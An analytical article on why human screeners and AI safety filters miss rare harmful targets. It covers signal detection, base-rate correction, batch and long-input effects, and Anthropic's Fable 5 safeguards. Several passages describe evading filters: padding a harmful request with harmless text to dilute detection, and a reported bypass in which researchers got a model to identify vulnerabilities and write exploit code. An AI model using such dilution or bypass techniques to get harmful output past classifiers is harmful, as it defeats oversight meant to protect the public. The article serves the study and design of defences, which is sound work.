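Becker and colleagues suggest that people may also miss rare targets because they look first at objects that share features with the targets they see most often. This would help explain why players miss the ultra-rare items in Airport Scanner. A player who looks first at anything shaped like a gun may look last at an item that appears once in a thousand bags.

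### Misses that people notice at once

Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), suspected that people often miss a rare target because they press the key for "absent" just before they see it. They had 20 volunteers look for tools among toys, clothes, birds and other objects, with a tool in 50%, 10% or 2% of the pictures. Half of the volunteers could reverse their last answer by pressing another key during the next picture.

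The table gives their results. The d′ and c columns follow from the average rates of the group that could not correct its answers.

| Prevalence | Miss rate, no correction | False-alarm rate, no correction | d′ | c | Miss rate, with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 3.7 | 0.59 | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 3.7 | 0.99 | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 3.7 | 1.37 | 10% |

Before making corrections, the volunteers with the extra key had missed 27% of the rarest targets, about the same share as the others. They used the key almost entirely to fix misses. Even the volunteers without it slowed down after a miss, although nobody told them they had made one. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that hasty key presses largely explain the effect, and that rarity does not raise the miss rate when people can correct themselves.

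That conclusion is stronger than the data support. With correction, the miss rate still rose from 4% to 10% as targets became rarer. The rise was not statistically significant, but the group had only ten people, and each saw just 20 targets at the lowest prevalence.

Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) then let people correct their answers in a search of realistic baggage images, but people still missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare. The results probably differ because the baggage targets were harder to recognise. Anyone who glimpses a hammer among toys and birds knows what it was, but a searcher may never recognise a knife seen edge-on beneath a laptop, and so wouldn't know there was a mistake to correct.

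Hasty key presses are unlikely to explain the missed cancers in Boston, because radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an image. By contrast, Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers answered in under three seconds on average, and airport officers take only a few seconds per bag. Wolfe and colleagues gave volunteers "speeding tickets" for answering too fast, and the volunteers slowed down but still missed many rare targets. Fleck and Mitroff reply that those volunteers may have just waited before starting to search. A button for recalling the last bag is still worth having at a checkpoint, since it costs little and catches some misses.

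Hit and false-alarm rates alone can't distinguish a stricter threshold from a habit of pressing "absent", because both raise misses and lower false alarms. The d′ values in the table are the same at all three prevalences, which is consistent with a pure change of threshold, but many of these misses were slips of the finger that had nothing to do with the strength of the evidence.

### Wandering minds

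Long runs of pictures with no target are boring, and bored people think about other things. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls 1,420 times each. The T appeared in 10% of the displays for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the searches, the program prompted them to report whether they had just been thinking about the task or something else.

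People missed more targets when they said their minds had wandered. Dewis and colleagues compared statistical models of those misses, and the best one included mind wandering but not prevalence. They do not rule out a separate effect of prevalence, partly because doing so would contradict two decades of research and partly because several models fitted almost equally well.

Another reason for caution is that misses may have led to the reports of mind wandering, rather than the reverse. The low-prevalence group reported clearly more wandering only on displays that contained a target. If rarity makes minds wander, it should do so on displays with and without a target, because nobody knows beforehand which kind will appear. Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers often noticed their own misses without feedback. If people in the new study did too, some may have answered "something else" because they had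 just missed a T.

Mind wandering also doesn't explain two typical features of the low-prevalence effect. It slowed people down when there was no target and led to more false alarms, whereas people are faster and make fewer false alarms when targets are rare. Boredom may well add to the misses, but it can't explain why people stop searching early.

### When missing more is reasonable

Wolfe compares looking for lions in a city park with looking for them on the Serengeti. In the park, nobody should search all day or raise the alarm at every glimpse of light brown fur. The optimal threshold for reporting a target rises as targets become rarer, so even an ideal observer would miss a larger share of them and raise fewer false alarms. Stopping sooner also makes sense, because each extra second of searching is less likely to find a target.

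People adjust in this direction, but by less than the formula for the best threshold implies. When prevalence falls from 50% to 2%, an ideal observer with a d′ of 3.7 would raise c by 1.04, provided the consequences of errors stay the same. Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers raised it by 0.78.

The radiologists in Boston adjusted far less than an ideal observer would. The odds of cancer were lower by a factor of about 330 in the clinic, where 0.3% of women had it, than in the test session, where half did. An ideal observer who gave misses and false alarms the same relative weight in both settings would require evidence 330 times as strong in the clinic. The rates that Evans and colleagues report imply that the radiologists required evidence only about twice as strong. (This assumes that the evidence follows bell curves of equal width for women with and without cancer, and the two settings probably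 didn't feel equally serious.) So although the radiologists missed more cancers in the clinic, they gave each possible miss much more weight there than in the test.

When a higher miss rate comes from the screener's threshold, it is a mistake only if that threshold gives misses and false alarms different weights from those that passengers, patients or the public would choose. There is good reason to expect a difference at airports. Donnelly and colleagues describe officers taking around six seconds over an image while passengers in the queue worry about missing flights. An officer sees the consequences of false alarms many times a day but will probably never see the consequences of letting a bomb through. Misses caused by slips of the finger or lapses of attention are mistakes whatever weights are chosen.

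Fleck and Mitroff told their volunteers that misses matter more and warned them against answering "absent" automatically. Without the correction key, the volunteers still missed 31% of the rarest targets, which suggests that the problem is not only how people weigh the two kinds of error. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Visual Search Gets Real*, Wolfe recalls that people who hear about the effect "say 'yes, yes, yes' and then miss it", and Wolfe misses targets this way too.

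Incentives work somewhat better than warnings. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023) found that rewarding people for finding rare targets weakened the effect, although prevalence still had a larger influence than reward. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports a smaller effect in people who are motivated or who get misleading feedback about their answers. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes in 2007, and according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that helped was a short period in which targets were common and people got feedback. It also raised false alarms, as a looser threshold should.

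### Does the ability to detect targets fall too?

Rarity may change only the threshold at which screeners report a target, or it may also make them worse at telling targets from harmless items. If only the threshold changes, a manager could recover the lost hits by accepting more false alarms. If ability also declines, no acceptable false-alarm rate would recover all of them. Researchers usually test for a decline by checking whether d′, a measure of this ability, stays constant, but that test is unreliable for baggage images.

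When Sterchi and colleagues asked officers to flag more freely, d′ fell, but d_a, which allows for curves of unequal width, stayed about the same. Eye tracking showed that the officers looked at the hidden item about as often as before, and they took longer over each image, so neither measure indicated that they had become worse at the job.

Several experiments that varied prevalence instead of instructions fit the same pattern. So when targets become rare and people grow stricter about reporting them, d′ should rise even if ability stays the same, and ability could fall while d′ stays constant. In Fleck and Mitroff's experiment, d′ is 3.7 throughout. If the curves for their pictures were as unequal as those for bags, d_a would fall from 3.3 at a prevalence of 50% to 3.0 at 2%. Nobody knows whether they were, and Sterchi and colleagues warn against assuming the same ratio for every task.

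For the newly trained airport officers, d′ was lower when threats were rare. Sterchi and colleagues take this as a sign that the relative widths of the curves vary between studies. It could also be a real loss of ability, since an officer who stops searching early collects less evidence. Practice could also explain it, because the officers did three rounds with rare threats before the round with common ones.

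The evidence from radiology is mixed. In the Boston study, the false-alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the session. If only the threshold had changed, the rates would have been further apart, at about 15% and 34%, assuming an average d′ and curves of equal width. The smaller gap may reflect some loss of ability in the clinic, but with only 50 healthy cases it could also be chance. In a laboratory study, Gur and colleagues (2003) found that prevalence made no difference to the area under radiologists' ROC curves. When they reanalysed the data in 2008, they found that the radiologists' confidence ratings had shifted with prevalence, as they would if only the threshold had moved.

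### When people widen their definition instead

Under some conditions, rarity has the opposite effect. Levari and colleagues (2018) asked people to sort dots into blue and purple. As blue dots became scarcer, people began to call some of the purple ones blue. Similarly, when people judged research proposals, they rejected more of the harmless ones as unethical proposals became scarcer. This is called prevalence-induced concept change. In signal detection terms, people's threshold for identifying a target becomes looser as targets become rarer, so false alarms increase.

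Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, tested whether feedback determines which of the two effects appears, as Lyu and colleagues (2021) had suggested for judgements of single items. In the first experiment, 106 people searched for a T among Ls and were told after each answer whether it was right. They missed more of the Ts and gave up sooner when 20% of displays contained a T than when 80% did. In the second experiment, 98 people did the same task without feedback, and prevalence had no reliable effect on misses or search time, but false alarms were more common when targets were rarer. Cox suggests that people with feedback know that targets are rare and adjust to it, while people without feedback suspect that they are missing some and loosen their threshold for reporting one.

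Feedback can't be the whole explanation, because Fleck and Mitroff found a large low-prevalence effect without giving any, though they did tell people before each set of pictures how common the targets would be. Dewis and colleagues gave no feedback either, and people still missed more targets at a prevalence of 10% than at 50%. The effect may depend on whether people are sure that targets are rare, however they learn it. The radiologists in Boston knew it from years of experience. Cox's prevalence of 20% is also much higher than is usual at a checkpoint or a clinic.

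Outside the laboratory, screeners often get more feedback about false alarms than about misses. A hand search shows an officer within minutes that a flagged bag was harmless, while a knife that gets through usually goes unreported. This should lead officers to require more evidence before flagging a bag, and threat image projection partly corrects the problem by showing them some of their misses. People who review flagged AI requests may seldom learn whether they were right, whichever way they decided. If Cox's explanation is correct, some of them could gradually start calling harmless requests harmful.

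## Whether AI classifiers miss more when harmful inputs are rare

A classifier that scores each request alone gives a request almost exactly the same score whether one in two requests is harmful or one in a million. Its miss rate can therefore change with prevalence only if something else changes too, such as the kind of harmful request people send. If casual misusers leave a service and skilled ones stay, harmful requests become rarer and harder to catch, so the same classifier misses a larger share of them.

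Most of the reasons why people miss rare targets don't apply to such a classifier.

| Why people miss rare targets | Does this apply to a classifier that scores each request alone? |
|---|---|
| They demand more evidence as targets become rarer | No, the threshold stays where the developer put it |
| They stop searching early | No, it processes the whole request every time |
| Their minds wander | No, the millionth request gets the same computation as the first |
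| They answer "absent" out of habit | No, it keeps no record of its earlier answers |
| They have hardly ever seen the target | Yes, if its training data had few examples of that kind of harm |

Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, had three small language models judge sentences one at a time, using collections of hate speech, offensive language and toxic comments in which 11% to 38% of the sentences were harmful. They then removed harmless sentences until half of those left were harmful. Across the nine pairings of model and collection, the hit rate rose in three and fell in six, with an average change of 0.3 percentage points. Precision rose in all nine because there were fewer harmless sentences to flag by mistake. For Llama 3 on toxic comments, it rose from 28% to 76%.

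The prevalence of harmful inputs can still affect a classifier through its training data, a statement in its prompt about how common harm is, or other material it reads at the same time.

### The mix of the training data

A classifier's score is roughly the probability that a request is harmful, but only for requests mixed in the same proportions as its training data. If half of the training examples were harmful, the score assumes a base rate of 50%. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker described a correction in 2002. It assumes that harmful requests look the same in use as in training, and that harmless ones do too, so that only the proportions differ. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a request is harmful are then the base-rate odds times a likelihood ratio that is the same in both settings. Let s be the score, π_t the prevalence in training, π the prevalence in use and p the corrected probability:

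ln(p/(1 − p)) = ln(s/(1 − s)) + ln(π/(1 − π)) − ln(π_t/(1 − π_t))

Correcting a classifier's score for the base rate means adding the log-odds of the base rate in deployment to the score's log-odds and subtracting the log-odds of the base rate in training, which is 0 if the training data is balanced. A score of 0.99 has log-odds of 4.6, and a prevalence of 1 in 100,000 has log-odds of −11.5. The sum is −6.9, or a probability of about 0.1%.

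| Score after balanced training | True probability if 1 in 100 is harmful | If 1 in 1,000 is | If 1 in 100,000 is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8% | 0.9% | 0.009% |
| 0.99 | 50% | 9% | 0.1% |
| 0.999 | 91% | 50% | 1% |
| 0.9999 | 99% | 91% | 9% |
| 0.999999 | 99.99% | 99.9% | 91% |

If the developer doesn't correct the scores and the filter blocks everything above 0.5, it produces many false alarms. On the earlier example service, which gets 100 harmful requests a day, a filter with a d′ of 4 would miss 2 of them and block 227,000 harmless requests. Human screeners err in the opposite direction, missing more harmful items when they are rare. If the developer corrects the scores but keeps the 0.5 threshold, the filter would miss 81 of the 100 harmful requests and block about 5 harmless ones.

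The correction adds the same amount to every request's log-odds, so it doesn't change their ranking or the ROC curve. A developer who sets the threshold by measuring false alarms on real traffic will block the same requests with or without it. The correction matters when someone treats the score as a probability, for example to apply the cost formula. If a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, the filter should block any request with more than about a 0.1% chance of being harmful. After balanced training, that threshold corresponds to an uncorrected score of about 0.99.

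Developers often make rare examples count for more in training. They may repeat the harmful examples or drop some of the harmless ones (resampling), or penalise errors on harmful examples more heavily (class weighting). Either method changes the base rate built into the score. If 1% of the examples are harmful and each of those counts 99 times, the classifier learns as if half were harmful, so the correction has to start from 50% rather than 1%.

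Training a classifier on the true proportions of harmful and harmless inputs would avoid the correction but leave too few harmful examples to learn from, which is a worse problem. A million examples of ordinary traffic might include ten harmful ones. The classifier would probably miss most harmful requests, partly because its scores would be low and partly because it would have seen so few of them. This is one reason developers add harmful examples written by other models.

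A little evidence suggests that the training mix affects safety filters as the formula predicts. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes early experiments in which changing from an even mix to twice as many safe examples as unsafe ones made a filter reclassify some borderline requests from unsafe to safe. In theory, this change should halve the filter's estimated odds that a request is unsafe, so requests that had scored between 0.5 and 0.67 would fall below 0.5. The report gives no figures to test this prediction. A few lines later, it attributes one model's being stricter than another to extra safe examples, which contradicts the experiments and may be a mistake.

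The correction depends on how accurate the filter's scores are. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) measured the average gap between filters' scores and the actual share of harmful items. For Llama Guard, an open filter from Meta, the gap ranged from 9 to 68 percentage points, depending on the test set. At a prevalence of 1 in 100,000, the difference between a score of 0.99 and 0.9999 matters a great deal, and an ordinary test set has too few items to show which is right. One of the paper's remedies estimates a filter's bias from its scores on a batch of items. This could make decisions depend on prevalence, because the average score depends on how many of the items are harmful.

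The correction is easy to apply to some filters. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) describes one that computes a probability from the first word of its answer and compares it with a threshold the operator can change. Raising the threshold has the same effect as correcting the score. The paper contrasts this filter with Qwen3Guard, which returns a written label and offers only a strict and a loose setting.

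### Telling a model how common harm is

Some filters are general-purpose language models given a written policy, so a developer could add a sentence about the base rate to the prompt. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) tested how such a sentence affects six small open models, each before and after the training that turns it into an assistant. The models judged whether German texts were written by a person or an AI, not whether they were harmful. The prompt stated that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts came from an AI.

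Raising the stated share from 20% to 80% should add 2.77 to the log-odds of every text, which multiplies the odds by 16. In the models without assistant training, the average shift was between 0.18 and 1.40, so the odds rose by a factor of 1.2 to 4. In five of the six assistant versions, the average shift was between 3.67 and 10.93, a factor of 39 to about 56,000. In the sixth, it was only 1.21. Stating the share of human texts first reduced the shift in one assistant model from 10.65 to 5.61. The assistant models gave more extreme log-odds in general, which may explain part of their overreaction.

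As with people, the stated rate mostly changed the threshold. In the 14 comparisons where the models' answers varied enough for a fair test, the threshold (c) shifted reliably every time, while sensitivity (d′) did so only three times. But these models performed poorly to begin with, and many did no better than chance. The same shift in threshold would change fewer decisions in a task with clearer evidence.

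Hida, Ribeiro and Hida (2026), in *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews*, found much weaker effects when they counted decisions. They had Llama 3.3 and GPT-5-mini choose which papers to include in five reviews of software engineering research, where 2.9% to 53% of the papers belonged. Adding the true percentage to the prompt changed 0.9% to 2.3% of Llama's decisions and 0.5% to 6.3% of GPT-5-mini's, in no consistent direction, and did not improve the results. When the models judged 20 papers at once, adding the percentage changed none of Llama's 6,642 decisions.

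The two findings can both be right, because Laubrock compared two very different stated rates, while Hida and colleagues compared a stated rate with none. A large shift in log-odds also changes no decisions if every item is far from the threshold. In 24 of Laubrock's 72 comparisons, c did not change because the model gave nearly every text the same answer at both rates. Neither study included a base rate near 1 in 100,000, which would require shifting the log-odds by 11.5 from an even split. A developer who wants a filter to allow for the base rate would do better to add the corresponding shift to the log-odds than to state the rate in the prompt.

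### Judging many items in one prompt

To save money, a developer can put many messages in one prompt and ask the model for a verdict on each. The model's context then includes the neighbouring messages, which show how common harm is among them, and its own earlier verdicts, something like a baggage screener's memory of recent bags.

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, had five open models rate the harm in 2,000 social media comments, alone and in batches of 25. Randomly regrouping the comments into new batches changed 13% to 16% of the decisions, while trivial changes such as rewording the instruction changed at most 6.5%. Both the neighbouring comments and the earlier verdicts affected the decisions. Replacing the earlier verdicts with those from another batch, while leaving the texts alone, changed 7% to 23% of decisions, depending on the model and task.

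Two of the five models also flagged far fewer comments in batches. Gemma 4's flag rate fell from 49% to 31% and Granite's from 59% to 43%, while the area under each model's ROC curve rose slightly. These two models seem to have applied a stricter threshold without getting worse at distinguishing harmful comments from harmless ones. The other three did not become much stricter, so the effect isn't general. Xie and Alanwar did not vary the share of harmful comments.

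Hida and colleagues come closer to testing the effect of prevalence, because the share of relevant papers varied widely across their five reviews. In the four reviews where 17% or fewer of the papers were relevant, judging papers in batches of 20 raised the share that Llama included by 4 to 11 percentage points. In the review where 53% were relevant, it lowered the share by 25 points. Batching thus made Llama more likely to include papers when relevant ones were rare, the reverse of the low-prevalence effect. GPT-5-mini showed no steady pattern. The reviews also differed in subject and difficulty, and only one had a high prevalence, so this is weak evidence about the effect of rarity.

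Some evidence suggests that putting many inputs in one prompt reduces accuracy only slightly. *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs* (2026) reports that six of eight models lost less than two points of accuracy when they labelled up to 100 tweets per prompt. But the labels were for things like topic and stance, and accuracy can stay stable even when many decisions change, if new errors replace old ones. This happened in the study by Xie and Alanwar, who recommend judging ambiguous items one per prompt.

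### Harm buried in a long input

The evidence of extra misses is much stronger when a filter has to find one harmful passage in a long document. In their main experiment, Ghorbanpour and Fraser mixed harmful and harmless sentences into numbered lists and asked three models which ones were harmful. The lists were mostly 600 to 6,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and 5%, 10%, 25% or 50% of the text was harmful. For all three models, hit rate and precision rose with the harmful share. The average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless sentences stopped improving at about 25%, because at higher shares the models flagged more of the harmless sentences.

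Precision would rise with prevalence even if the models' judgments stayed the same, but the hit rate would not. One explanation is that the models roughly matched the number of flags to the number of harmful sentences. They flagged far too many sentences when judging them one at a time, but in lists they flagged close to the true share. Matching flags to targets would by itself raise the miss rate at low prevalence. A judge with a d′ of 2 who always flags as many items as there are targets catches 84% of the targets when half the items are targets, and 52% when 5% are.

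In a further experiment, Ghorbanpour and Fraser kept the number of harmful sentences fixed and added harmless ones. Hit rate and precision fell, but the lists also got longer, which may have contributed to the drop.

In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) separated the two explanations using real safety filters. They hid short harmful or harmless samples in neutral Wikipedia text and tested 15 filters, counting strict and loose modes separately. As the total length grew from about 250 to 32,000 words, the hit rate fell by an average of 50 percentage points, while the share of harmless inputs that the filters passed fell by only about 1 point. The hit rate of the most robust filter, GPT-OSS-Safeguard, fell from 84% to 69%.

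For comparison, the researchers filled the same lengths by repeating the harmful sample, so the whole input was harmful. The average hit rate fell from 85% to 68% as inputs got longer, compared with a fall from 76% to 25% when the filler was Wikipedia text. Length alone lowers the hit rate somewhat, but most of the drop with Wikipedia text comes from the shrinking share of harmful text.

The next table gives the results for three of the filters. The values of d′ and c follow from the hit and false-alarm rates.

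| Filter | Length in words | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 250 | 66% | 8% | 1.8 | 0.50 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 32,000 | 15% | 2% | 1.1 | 1.58 |
| Qwen3Guard, strict | 250 | 88% | 15% | 2.2 | −0.07 |
| Qwen3Guard, strict | 32,000 | 33% | 5% | 1.2 | 1.05 |
| PolyGuard | 250 | 92% | 33% | 1.8 | −0.48 |
| PolyGuard | 32,000 | 50% | 22% | 0.8 | 0.38 |

When harmful inputs were rare, all three classifiers became less willing to flag an input as harmful, as people do, but they also lost much of their ability to tell harmful inputs from harmless ones. That loss would be even larger if the curves for harmful and harmless inputs differed in width as much as those for baggage images.

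The filter processes every word, so the misses don't come from ending the search early. A language model combines information from different parts of a text by giving them different weights, called attention. Chen and colleagues measured how much attention six of the filters gave the harmful passage when producing their verdicts. This attention fell by a factor of 3 to 5 as the Wikipedia text grew, and the evidence for "unsafe" weakened too. Cutting the input down to the harmful passage raised the hit rate from 48% to 70%. Cutting it to an equally long piece of the Wikipedia text lowered the hit rate to 24%, so the shorter length did not explain the improvement.

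An attacker can create this kind of rarity by padding a harmful request with harmless text. The obvious defence is to split long inputs and check each piece, which Chen and colleagues found to work well, but this also increases false alarms. A filter that wrongly flags 1 in 2,000 harmless pieces would flag about 5% of harmless documents with 100 pieces each, if its errors were independent.

### A long run of normal events

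Monitors of AI agents face another kind of rarity, in which hundreds of routine steps come before one that matters. In *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure*, Mao (2026) had three small models call a software tool repeatedly, with failure rates from 1 in 5 to 1 in 10,000. Mao measured the length of the models' explanations of a failure and their stated confidence, but not whether they detected the failure.

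When the models had to explain each failure immediately, their explanations were longest, at 28 words, when 1 call in 20 failed. They averaged 17 to 19 words at the three lowest rates. The curve was not statistically distinguishable from a flat line. Mao also partly simulated the lowest rates, because no failures had occurred in runs of 50 calls. He inserted one failure per run, after a note describing a long streak of successes and a short series of written-out successes.

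One small result is more relevant to detection. When nobody told the models that a call had failed, Qwen3 described the faulty output correctly in two of three cases but still concluded that it was normal. Llama 3.1 called the same fault unusual in two of three. Three cases per model are too few to show a difference between the models, and the comparison doesn't measure the effect of rarity.

Mao took the idea for the study from research on human vigilance but warns against assuming the same cause, since vigilance depends on attention and physiology and has "no obvious analogue in a stateless next-token predictor". The warning also applies to the results above. Models in long contexts sometimes miss more when harm is rare, but the evidence points to diluted attention and the influence of neighbouring items rather than boredom or fatigue.

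### An experiment on a real filter

A filter that scores each request alone does not miss a larger share of harmful requests just because they are rare. Filters clearly do miss more when harmful content makes up only a small share of a single long input. It is still unclear whether rarity increases misses for a filter that judges many separate requests together, because none of these studies varied the harmful share of such a filter's traffic while keeping everything else the same.

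The experiment would be fairly cheap. A developer could take 1,000 harmful requests and place each one among 24 others of similar length, always in the same position. The developer would vary the number of harmful neighbours between 0, 1, 6 and 12 and compare the hit rates. Repeating this with 1,000 harmless requests would give the false-alarm rates, which are needed to tell whether d′ or only the threshold had changed. Each condition would need several random sets of neighbours. If a new set changes about 15% of decisions, as in the study by Xie and Alanwar, even a single comparison should be enough to detect a change of 3 or 4 percentage points in the hit rate. The developer could also run each request alone as a check, since those results should not change.

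Experiments don't need a condition in which only 1 request in 100,000 is harmful. In a batch of 25, a harmful request has at least one harmful neighbour 21% of the time if 1 request in 100 is harmful, and 2% of the time if 1 in 1,000 is. At lower rates, its neighbours are almost always all harmless, so the batch looks much the same however rare harm is. A model that keeps no memory between batches therefore can't learn from its prompts that harm is rarer than about 1 in 1,000.

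The people who run a filter remember its past results, and they can produce a low-prevalence effect themselves. Suppose a developer keeps adjusting the threshold so that half of all flags are correct, perhaps to limit the reviewers' workload. With a d′ of 4, the filter would miss about 5% of harmful requests when 1 in 100 requests is harmful, and about 70% when 1 in 100,000 is.

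## How developers trade missed misuse against over-refusal

Anthropic deliberately blocks many requests to its model Claude Fable 5 that it believes are harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that a request must look very clearly safe to pass the filter, and calls the probably harmless requests that the filter blocks a "safety margin". Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

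The formula for the best threshold gives a more exact definition of the safety margin, as the range between that threshold and a 50% chance of harm, above which a request is more likely harmful than not. When a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, the threshold is about 0.1%, so the filter should block a request with a 5% chance of harm even though it is very likely harmless. A developer who thinks misses are worse, or who is less sure of the filter's scores, will want a wider margin.

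The margin also protects against some attacks. Suppose a disguise lowers the evidence against a harmful request by one standard deviation. A filter with a d′ of 4 and a threshold midway between the two curves catches 97.7% of undisguised harmful requests but only 84% of disguised ones. Lowering the threshold by one standard deviation brings the hit rate for disguised requests back to 97.7% but raises the false-alarm rate from 2.3% to 16%. Anthropic argues that the bypasses people had reported by the end of June 2026 worked only for requests within the margin, not for the dangerous requests it is meant to guard against.

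### Four categories of cybersecurity request

Where the margin lies depends on what counts as a target. For cybersecurity, Anthropic sorts requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's filter should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, spreading malware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (breaking into a system to test it), writing exploits | Block, until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to trusted users |
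| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow, though the margin catches some |

A better classifier would help little in the high-risk category. An authorised tester and a burglar can type the same words, differing only in who they are and whether they have permission. If the filter receives only the text, it can't distinguish them (d′ is zero), and the developer can only block both or neither.

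Anthropic chose to block both, which affects how it counts mistakes. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the next version of the model, defines false positives as uses that the classifier is not intended to block. By that definition, the filter works correctly when it stops a penetration tester who has a signed contract. Published false-positive figures therefore leave out much of the legitimate security work that the filter blocks.

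The harm from a miss also depends on what an attacker could get elsewhere. Anthropic tries to stop Fable 5 from finding software flaws that other widely available models can't find. If many models can find a flaw, blocking Fable 5 protects nobody and makes it harder for the software's owner to fix the flaw. The boundary between blocked and allowed requests should therefore move as other models improve, even if the filter and its users stay the same.

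### How fallback changes the calculation

In Anthropic's apps, a flagged request to Fable 5 usually goes to a weaker model, and the user sees a notice. Anthropic says flagged requests about biology and chemistry currently go to Claude Opus 5, and those about offensive cybersecurity go to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic calling this rerouting "a far better experience than an outright refusal".

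If that is right, a false alarm costs less and the filter should be stricter. Let v be the share of the stronger model's value to an innocent user that the weaker model preserves, and let h be the share of the harm that a malicious user could still do with the weaker model. A false alarm then costs only (1 − v) of what a refusal would cost, and a miss does only (1 − h) more harm than a hit. The filter should flag a request when

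likelihood ratio > ((1 − π)/π) × (C_F/C_M) × (1 − v)/(1 − h)

The service in the earlier example receives 10 million requests a day, 100 of them harmful. Its filter has a d′ of 4, and a miss is as bad as 1,000 refusals. If the service refuses every flagged request, the best threshold misses 20 harmful requests a day and refuses 8,100 harmless ones. If it instead sends flagged requests to a fallback model that gives harmless users 90% of the value of a normal answer and is no use to attackers, the best threshold misses 8 harmful requests a day and flags 50,000 harmless ones. More harmless users are affected, but each loses a tenth as much as they would from a refusal, so their total loss falls from 8,100 refusals to the equivalent of 5,000.

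The argument for a stricter filter weakens if the fallback model is dangerous too. If it could do half as much harm as the stronger model, the required likelihood ratio falls by a factor of 5 instead of 10. If it preserved the same share of the harm as of the benefit, fallback would give no reason for a stricter filter. This may be why the fallback model differs by subject. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Opus 5 answers biology questions itself because Anthropic considers it less dangerous in that subject, but passes flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8.

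An average value of v also hides large differences between users. A student who asks why tall giraffes survive will hardly notice a switch to Opus. Someone halfway through a long technical project may notice it a lot, because Fable 5's lead over other models is largest on long and complex tasks, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). After a switch, the conversation stays on Opus until the user changes it back, and it may then switch again because the message that set off the filter is still in the conversation.

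paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, points to a measurement of this cost in Anthropic's own results. Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, and Fable scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line. Anthropic attributed the gap to the cybersecurity safeguards, although the tasks, by paddo's account, had nothing to do with attacking computers. The blogger also notes that in Anthropic's attack tests, every successful break came on the fallback model. A needless switch could therefore leave a user with a model that is easier to attack as well as less capable.

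### Claude Fable 5 from June to November 2026

Anthropic tuned Fable 5's safeguards conservatively so that it could release the model "both safely and quickly" on 9 June, and reported that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. The safeguards blocked almost all biology requests. *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (Business Insider, 2026) reports that when a reporter asked about the types of cancer and how cancer misinformation spreads online, the conversation promptly switched to Opus 4.8.

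The angriest complaints were about Anthropic's plan to secretly degrade answers to requests that seemed aimed at building frontier language models. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who called the plan "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, who called it "shockingly hostile". Anthropic made this safeguard visible to users almost at once, as Goldman (2026) reported on 10 June in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. In a statement quoted by the developer Willison (2026), the company apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals.

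Two days later the company was in trouble over a missed detection. Amazon researchers had bypassed the safeguards and got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. On 12 June the US government responded with export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended Fable 5 for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June and the model returned the next day.

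According to Anthropic, this miss was nearly harmless, because several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities and every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Yet users lost access to the company's best public model for almost three weeks because of the bypass. That gives a developer good reason to treat any reported miss as very damaging, whatever the risk to the public. Airport officers rarely hear about their misses, so they have an incentive to discount them.

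On 30 June Anthropic announced a retrained cybersecurity classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but Anthropic did not say how many more. In July, many users thought the model itself had got worse. According to paddo, an outside benchmarking firm found within a day that the cause was a classifier passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

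Biology users had to wait until August while Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's "constitution", the rules that describe what to block and what to allow. Anthropic consulted experts inside and outside the company, wrote detailed exceptions for harmless uses, and retrained the classifier on new data made from the rules. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published on 7 August, reports that biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in testing. The change mainly helped students, clinicians and people with everyday health questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

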